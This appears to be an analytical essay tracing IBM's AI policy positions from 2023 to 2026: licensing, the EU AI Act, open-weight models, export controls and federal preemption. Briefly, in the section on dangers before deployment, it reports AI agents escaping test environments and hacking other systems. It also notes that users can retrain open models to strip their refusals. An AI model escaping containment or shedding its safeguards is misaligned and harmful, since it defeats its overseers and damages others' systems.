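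Montgomery was more definite in her written answers to the senators, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), dated 5 June. She wrote that IBM wanted the rules enforced through agencies with technical expertise "rather than through a private right of action", meaning lawsuits by the people harmed. Hawley had proposed such lawsuits at the hearing. Altman had called for a new framework for liability, but Montgomery thought that existing common law would settle most cases. She left some room for new powers by also asking for a way to identify harms that existing agencies could not remedy.

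### The case for licensing

Microsoft published a blueprint for AI regulation shortly after the hearing. It wanted a new agency to license "highly capable" foundation models, according to Axios, and to leave the rest of the industry alone. Like Altman, Microsoft thought the best basis for licensing was a model's abilities or its specific risks. Nobody yet had a reliable way to measure these, so it proposed using computing power in the meantime.

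One advantage of licensing over rules on uses is that the government acts before the product exists or reaches the public. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where a company needs permission to build a plant and can lose that permission. If a mistake could be very large or irreversible, fining the company afterwards is little help. A rich company may also fear losing its licence more than paying a fine.

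Hawley's own framework included licensing, but he told Axios that he had in mind something closer to a disclosure scheme with some safeguards. His main fear was that AI would give the largest companies still more power, so he did not want a system that only they could afford. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, believed that smaller companies could be brought into such a system but did not explain how. At the hearing he had warned that the companies' staff would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

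The nuclear and wrench comparisons each depend on an answer to the question in dispute, which was whether the most capable AI models were dangerous in themselves. A reactor, unlike a wrench, can cause a disaster without anyone misusing it. Governments already treat some objects as dangerous in themselves. For example, most countries require permits for explosives, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. In 2023, neither side had much evidence about AI models that did not yet exist.

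### IBM turns against licensing

On 7 July 2023 IBM sent comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI strategy. MeriTalk reported that IBM asked the administration to concentrate on "empowering every agency to be an AI agency". IBM argued that federal regulators already know finance, health, transport and consumer protection, and that this knowledge matters more than general AI expertise. Google also opposed a single regulator.

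This is persuasive for the bank's scoring model, but less so for a model that no bank or hospital has yet adopted, because no sector's regulator has an obvious reason to look at it.

In its comments, IBM also called licensing "an enormous obstacle" to the chain of companies that build, adapt and sell AI, according to Axios. It argued that a licence would not keep up with changing knowledge of the technology's risks and abilities. The burden would be huge if every company that adapted a model needed a licence, but Altman and Microsoft wanted to license only the small number of developers at the frontier. The argument about changing knowledge is stronger, although it also applies to any list of high-risk uses.

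Krishna set out the position as three tenets in an essay carried by the South African site IT-Online. He asked governments to regulate the risk of AI rather than its algorithms, to hold creators and deployers accountable rather than grant them immunity from liability, and to support open innovation rather than a licensing regime. The Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper, published the same tenets nearly two years after the hearing.

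Krishna cited computer chips as a precedent, writing that governments have never licensed the invention of new chips but instead regulate when, where and how people use them. The comparison is right about invention, but it omits the export rules that the United States had introduced in October 2022, which require companies to get a licence to send chips above certain performance levels to China. Those rules depend on both the destination, as IBM would want, and the chip's capabilities. Chip regulation therefore supports IBM's case against licensing development, but it is also an example of a government using a technical threshold to decide which products need control.

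Krishna's second tenet was less strict than it sounds. He said, for example, that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable. But Montgomery had already told the Senate that IBM saw no need for a new liability framework and did not want private lawsuits to enforce the new AI rules. Together, these positions mean that ordinary law should continue to apply to AI companies and that agencies should enforce any rules added to it.

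Krishna opposed licensing on competition grounds. He warned that licences would raise costs, hurt small companies and open-source developers, and lead to "regulatory capture", where an industry comes to control its own regulator. Supporters of licensing shared some of this fear. Altman told the Senate that rules should not impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not, and Marcus called capture an obvious danger. They thought a high threshold for licensing would protect smaller developers. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a developer of open models, was not convinced. He told Axios that such a threshold might let "a handful of firms" continue advanced research while shutting out everyone else.

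IBM had a commercial reason to agree with Brooks. A week before the hearing, it had announced watsonx, a platform for businesses to build with foundation models. If licensing reduced the number of developers, these businesses would depend more on a few of IBM's largest competitors. The competition argument could still be right, and Hawley, who had no such commercial interest, shared the concern.

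Padilla led IBM's government affairs during this campaign, but others made the main public statements. Montgomery testified, Krishna wrote the essay, and IBM issued the July comments in its own name. Padilla's remark on IBM's policy page, "At IBM we engage in policy, not politics", does not mention licensing.

### A bill that IBM supported

Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubted that the industry's enthusiasm for regulation would last. He told Axios that once legislators introduced specific bills, companies would find something wrong with each one, as social media companies had done.

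IBM did support at least one bill, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar sponsored in 2023 with four colleagues from both parties. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), Senator Thune's office published an endorsement from Gary Cohn, IBM's vice chairman. Cohn called the bill "thoughtful and practical" and said it would treat open-source and proprietary AI equally.

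This is weak evidence against Barrett's prediction, at least for IBM. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, also welcomed the bill for its risk-based approach and "common-sense provisions". A company gives up little by supporting a bill that its industry likes, and Congress never passed this one. IBM's reaction to a law that took effect despite its objections would be better evidence, and the EU soon had such a law.

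### How the EU came to regulate models

The 2021 draft of the AI Act placed few obligations on companies that supply pre-trained models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how that changed. The Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. In late 2021 the member states' negotiators, then chaired by Slovenia, proposed explicitly excluding general-purpose AI. France reversed this in 2022 by extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways.

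The member states settled their common position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. It still regulated AI by use, and it left a large gap because a model's developer could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT, and in June 2023 it voted to put duties directly on developers of foundation models. Whether to regulate these developers became one of the most contested and heavily lobbied questions in the final negotiations.

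IBM took part in that debate. Its *Global Approaches to AI Policymaking* describes an online discussion of laws on foundation models that the company held on 25 October, evidently in 2023. Leclerc moderated, and the speakers included Montgomery and Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament who was involved in the negotiations. IBM's published advice that year was still to focus on deployers.

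In the deal they reached on 8 December 2023, the negotiators rejected part of this advice. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply however the model is used, though they are lighter for open models.

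Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with especially powerful abilities. Their providers must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

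As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word fragment the model reads. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 200 billion weights that reads the same amount needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

The threshold is attractive mainly because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. But it measures computing rather than danger. A small model trained on the right data may be more dangerous than a large one, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. The Act allows for this to some extent, since the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, and a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The EU thus accepted much the same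 compromise that Altman and Microsoft had suggested, using computing as a stand-in for ability. It did not adopt licensing, so a provider needs no permit to train or release a model.

Kutterer thought it unclear whether these rules abandoned the risk-based approach. They depart from IBM's version, which ties risk to use, but IBM's own principles support some of them. Montgomery had told the Senate that rules should target those "best equipped to remediate problems", and the developer is best equipped to fix a fault in the training data. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, justified the Act's division of duties on similar grounds. Developers control a model's design and can foresee some dangers common to many uses, such as help with writing malware, while deployers control the setting in which people use it.

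Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply until official standards are ready. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and IBM signed it, while Meta refused. IBM's signature is better evidence that it accepts regulation than its support for the Thune-Klobuchar bill, because the code implements duties on models, which IBM had not wanted the law to focus on.

### Dangers before deployment

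Montgomery told the Senate that the law should regulate AI at "the point at which technology meets society". The most serious objection to precision regulation is that some dangers arise before that point. A model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous if someone steals its weights from the developer, even if it has no customers or approved use. Altman said at the hearing that OpenAI saw no reason yet to hold back from training its next model, but that a time might come when training itself would be dangerous.

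An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, can also do harm while its developer is still testing it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that year that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. A rule that applies only once a bank or hospital adopts a model would take effect too late in such a case.

IBM's best reply is that testing an agent is also a way of using it. A company that runs an agent with access to tools and a network has deployed it, even if only to its own staff, and is best placed to contain it. Lawmakers could add such tests to the list of high-risk uses and require an impact assessment, a secure test environment and prompt reports of any escape. A licence would not necessarily have done better, since a licensed developer can also build an insecure test environment. A specific rule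 on containment would have helped, and precision regulation is meant to produce such rules.

This reply works for escapes during testing, but it changes IBM's position more than it may seem to. Almost every developer tests its models, and a spelling checker doesn't need the same precautions as an agent that can break into computers, so the rule would have to depend on what the model can do. Theft is even harder to describe as a use, because the developer has to protect the weights even when nobody is running the model. IBM could accept duties of this kind and still oppose licensing, as the EU's negotiators did, but it would have to stop claiming that the law should regulate only uses.

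## Open models, federal preemption and voluntary assessments, 2023 to 2026

Developers of open models publish the models' weights, as IBM does with its Granite models. From late 2023, IBM made defending this practice a central part of its AI policy, and Padilla himself spoke in favour of it.

### The AI Alliance

On 5 December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI. More than 50 companies, universities and other organisations joined, including AMD, Intel, Dell and the Linux Foundation. According to Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, the members planned to share benchmarks and safety tools, develop open models and produce teaching material on subjects including "precision regulation for AI". Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not join. They had already formed the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic.

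Padilla thought these rivals were using safety fears to protect their business. He called it a "classic regulatory capture approach of trying to raise fears about open-source innovation" (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). He added that Microsoft had for decades opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office. IBM had backed the open-source operating system Linux since the 1990s, so Padilla saw this as an old dispute. The rivals could have had selfish motives and still been right about the danger.

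Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab set out the policy the same day. He wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, "regardless of whether it is open or closed", and to reject licensing. This follows from precision regulation. A bank that scores loan applicants should have the same duties whether it downloads its model or rents one, and it will probably obey the law either way. The harder cases involve people who download a model in order to break the law.

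### Four reasons for openness

IBM made its fullest case for open models in *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), its advice to the Trump administration, which Montgomery signed on 28 February 2025. IBM began with safety, arguing that if more people can examine a model, someone is more likely to find its biases and weaknesses. It gave the example of "self-destructing models", a technique that makes a model harder to adapt to harmful purposes, and argued that the technique's inventors had needed open weights to develop it.

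The comparison with open-source software is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Having the weights still helps outsiders, who can run tests that they could not run through a company's online service.

IBM's next reason was cost, since a small company that downloads a model avoids the expense of training one. It can also run the model and keep its customers' data on its own computers. David Cox, who leads IBM's work on AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that open models help companies and regulators inspect what they use (Cox (2025), in *Testimony of David Cox*). An open model would give the bank with the credit-scoring system some of the supplier's knowledge, but the weights would not show what data the model was trained on. Cox said IBM publishes details of Granite's training data. The bank would need those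 details from any supplier, whether the model was open or closed.

IBM also argues that if lower costs let many companies build on good models, a few large developers cannot keep the benefits for themselves or decide alone how the technology develops.

IBM's last reason was that the more developers abroad build on American open models, the more technological power stays within the American sphere of influence. This argument has become less secure. In November 2026 Krishna estimated that China was about six months ahead in open models, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026). Developers abroad may choose the best free model, wherever it comes from. IBM can reasonably reply that restricting American models would leave even more of that market to Chinese ones.

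### Weights that nobody can take back

Requests to a closed model go to its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, close an account or replace the model. Users of an open model have their own copy, which the developer cannot take back. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can train it further until it stops refusing. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI named the removal of safeguards as a substantial security risk of publishing a model's weights.

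The order also asked the Commerce Department to study open models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported in July 2024 that the government should not restrict their weights "at this time". The AI Alliance welcomed the report and quoted the agency's plan to collect evidence, evaluate it and stay ready to act. According to Axios, the agency also wanted thresholds for when policy should change and was prepared to restrict access over biological risks. IBM cited the report in 2025 as support for openness, but did not mention the monitoring or the possible restrictions.

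IBM replied more directly to the objection in July 2026, when it signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 companies and groups. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. The signatories admitted that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability. They added that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because those can also be breached or misused.

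This reply works fairly well for computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it. Even there, attackers have an advantage if they get the model before hospitals and power companies install the repairs. The reply is weaker for biology, because a defender with the same model cannot repair everyone's immune system, and a vaccine takes months at best.

IBM's evidence on biological weapons was a study by RAND, an American research institute. RAND had teams plan an attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. IBM told the administration that leading models gave bad actors no advantage over Google searches. That conclusion is too strong for a small study of planning, and the models RAND tested are now very old, since it published the results in early 2024.

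By 2025 two leading developers were less confident. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had proved that its model gave this help, and carrying out a plan in a laboratory is much harder than writing one. The size of the risk is still uncertain in 2026, but the RAND study is no longer a good reason to dismiss it. The precautions would also be hard to apply to an open model, because its users can remove them.

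### The essay after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. The plan, called Project Glasswing, was to let defenders use it first. Two days after the announcement, Rob Thomas, the head of IBM's software business, responded in an essay, *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026).

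Thomas argued that AI was turning from a product into infrastructure on which other systems depend. A company can keep a product closed, but no single company can foresee every way infrastructure might fail. He called restricted access "an understandable instinct" but thought scrutiny usually improves security more than concealment does. He concluded that openness was now "a design requirement".

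He did not answer the hard question of whether Anthropic should have published Mythos's weights. Publishing them would have let thousands of researchers study the model, but it would also have given criminals a powerful tool while many of the flaws it could find were still unfixed. Giving defenders a head start is a sensible answer to that problem, and it requires someone to control access.

IBM soon used such arrangements itself. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat joined Project Glasswing on 19 May, according to StorageReview's *IBM and Red Hat Launch $5B Project Lightwell, Join Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. In June, IBM also joined OpenAI's cyber-defence programme and began selling a service that uses OpenAI's models to find flaws in customers' software (IBM, 2026). These moves suggest that IBM saw value in controlled access to the most capable models.

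### How IBM earns money from open software

IBM bought Red Hat in 2019. Red Hat publishes the code of its version of Linux and charges organisations for a licence to use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Red Hat launch $5B Project Lightwell to boost open-source security* (2026). Thomas described the same business in general terms when he wrote that open source moves value "up the stack", towards reliability, implementation and expertise, all of which IBM sells. If models become cheap and interchangeable, IBM's customers depend less on OpenAI or Anthropic and have more to spend on IBM's services.

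Krishna estimated that open models cost 10% to 25% as much per token as the leading closed ones, according to *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. A token is the word fragment developers use to measure usage. In November 2026 he forecast that open models would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years.

In May 2026 IBM committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to Project Lightwell, an effort to find and repair flaws in open-source software (IBM 2026). The project weakens the simplest version of IBM's safety argument, since open code can go unexamined for years unless someone pays people to check it.

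Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its view of open models. IBM fits the pattern well, but OpenAI is an exception. It sells closed models, yet it appeared on a longer list of the July letter's signatories, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Microsoft, which Padilla had accused of opposing open source for decades, was among the original 25 signatories.

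### "AI diplomacy" and common standards

Padilla had probably left IBM before Montgomery signed the 2025 submission. Cox's testimony, Thomas's essay, the open letter and Krishna's remarks of 2025 and 2026 all came after he left.

Much of the submission concerned foreign policy. IBM wanted the State Department's envoy for emerging technologies to lead an "AI diplomacy" strategy to promote American open models abroad, protect access to foreign markets and defend American companies' use of copyrighted material for training. It also asked NIST to keep promoting standards led by American industry. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for finding and reducing harms, would help persuade allies to adopt similar policies.

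Common standards had been part of IBM's plan since 2020. In May 2023 IBM published proposals for strengthening trade between the EU and the United States, which it listed under both AI and trade. Common standards save a supplier money by letting it test its model once and sell it on both sides of the Atlantic, and they make it easier for a bank in Frankfurt to compare models from different countries. By 2025 IBM was putting more weight on American leadership. A standard can serve both trade and American leadership, but European governments may be slower to trust one that Washington promotes as a tool of American influence.

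### Chips, weights and the rule about uses

IBM asked the administration to focus future export controls on hardware, "not AI model weights or software". One option was to limit the number of GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI) that certain countries could operate together in one data centre or region.

This is hard to reconcile with IBM's rule that governments should regulate uses rather than technology. The same GPUs can forecast the weather or design a weapon, and a limit on their number restricts both uses. Such a limit makes sense only if a large amount of computing is a concern regardless of how it is used. Altman and Microsoft had given much the same reason in 2023 for licensing models above a computing threshold.

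The best defence of IBM's position is practical, as it was for facial recognition exports. Officials can rarely see how a technology is used abroad, but they can stop a shipment. Model weights are much harder to control because anyone can copy them in minutes, and border checks can't stop them once a developer has published them. But IBM now wanted to leave software out of export controls, although in 2020 it had wanted export licences for face-matching algorithms, which are also software. It could argue that those algorithms, unlike a general-purpose model, have a narrow purpose.

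The plan also has a gap. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a powerful model could download an American one, which takes far fewer chips to run. IBM would probably count that as a success, because the country would then depend on American technology. But if the controls were meant to keep the model's abilities away from that country, they would have failed.

At a White House event in December 2025, IBM CEO Arvind Krishna asked President Trump to ease country-specific restrictions on IBM's chips (Roy (2025), in *IBM CEO Asks Trump To Reduce Chip Controls For Some Countries*). He complained that controls on semiconductors restrict "the entire system". Trump asked him for a list of countries.

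### From required to voluntary assessments

The submission proposed lighter domestic regulation than Montgomery had recommended to the Senate. In 2023 she had said it was "precisely the time to define and build the right guardrails", and that the law should require impact assessments for higher-risk uses. The submission, which she signed less than two years later, recommended "a permissive regulatory regime" in which the assessments would be voluntary.

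| | 2020 paper | 2023 testimony | 2025 submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Companies should study high-risk uses in detail and in writing | The law should require them for higher-risk uses | Voluntary for high-risk uses |
| Audits | Auditors should be able to check the assessments, but the paper names no auditor | Companies should attest that they have done the assessments | No mandatory audits by outsiders |
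| Disclosure | Companies should tell consumers and businesses what a system is for | The law should make developers disclose how they built a model, how it performs and what data they used | Rules should tell people when they are dealing with AI and what data trained the model |
| Bias testing | Before and after release, with standards and a safe harbor as incentives | Part of the required assessment | Companies should test high-risk systems themselves and be open about it, apparently by choice |

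IBM's retreat from its 2023 testimony is clearest on assessments. The change from its 2020 position is smaller, because Hagemann and Leclerc had already relied partly on voluntary standards, so the 2023 testimony looks like the exception. Montgomery testified when senators of both parties were asking for strict rules, while the 2025 submission went to an administration that wanted fewer rules. IBM may have changed its mind, but it seems at least as likely that it adapted to its audience.

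IBM's view of audits also shifted. *Government and Regulatory Affairs*, an undated policy page apparently from 2024, favours "regular audits of algorithms" and public reports on their effects. That does not strictly contradict the submission, since a company can audit itself. But an applicant rejected by the bank's model would have more reason to trust an outside auditor than the bank.

Other parts of IBM's position hardly changed. It still wanted stricter treatment for high-risk uses, different duties for developers and deployers, and disclosure of training data. It also accepted that general-purpose models might need new rules "at some point", but thought untested rules were too risky for now.

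### One federal law or fifty state laws

Voluntary assessments matter more when combined with preemption. IBM asked the administration to work with Congress on a law that would override state AI laws, because it feared their conflicting definitions and duties would "wreak havoc" on the industry. The complaint is partly fair, since a company that sells hiring software in 50 states could face 50 definitions of a high-risk use. But a weak federal law would remove state duties as well as the conflicts between them.

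Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring, required deployers to carry out impact assessments and left enforcement to the state's attorney general instead of private lawsuits. Montgomery had asked Congress for much the same thing a year earlier, and IBM's 2025 definition of a "consequential decision" closely followed Colorado's wording. Yet under IBM's plan, Congress could have overridden the law and freed Colorado employers from the assessment requirement.

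Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the challenge, Andy Jung wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation. A court blocked enforcement within weeks, and Colorado's legislators advanced a narrower replacement.

In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against Senator Ted Cruz's proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws. That October, Krishna said he was sorry it had failed and that there should be federal legislation, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). When the reporters asked which AI rules the federal government should impose, he pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection but named no new rule. Taken literally, that answer would mean preempting state AI laws without adding any new federal rules, which is less than IBM had requested in February.

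Two of the 2026 proposals match IBM's ideas in different ways. One is the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, which would have a federal centre develop voluntary best practices and would create testbeds, both similar to requests in the 2020 paper. The Office of Sen. Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) includes statements from five supporters, but IBM is not one of them. This is weak evidence about IBM's view, since a company can support a bill without appearing on such a list.

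Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the other proposal as a discussion draft on 4 June, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Jung explained that it would stop states from regulating AI model development for three years but let them keep regulating how people deploy and use AI. The draft would therefore protect model developers from state rules that IBM considers misdirected. It would do little about the patchwork of state laws, because states could still write different rules for AI in hiring or lending. IBM does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft.

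The dispute over federal preemption was still unresolved at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the industry group CCIA was pressing for a single national rulebook while Congress considered a federal floor. A floor normally sets a minimum that states may exceed, so it would not give IBM the uniform rules it wants.

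### Krishna's "Goldilocks middle"

In a television interview that PYMNTS dates to 5 May 2026, Krishna said that too many rules would be terrible and too few might lead to bad outcomes, so the country had to find "the Goldilocks middle". He praised banking regulators for treating AI as they treat other technology and regulating what banks do with it, the approach IBM calls precision regulation.

Krishna's answer on national security was newer. Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* reported that the government had begun to examine models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for security risks. Krishna said this "serves everybody very well" if officials reach a judgement within a few days or weeks, but warned against "a bloated bureaucracy".

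Such a review examines the model itself, before anyone knows all the ways customers will use it. A few weeks may be enough to test for known dangers, such as the ability to break into computers, but may not reveal abilities that appear only when users connect the model to other tools. Krishna did not say what should happen if the reviewers found a serious danger. If they could stop the release, the review would work much like the licence he opposed in 2023. Otherwise, the developer could release the model anyway, and nobody could later take back an open model.
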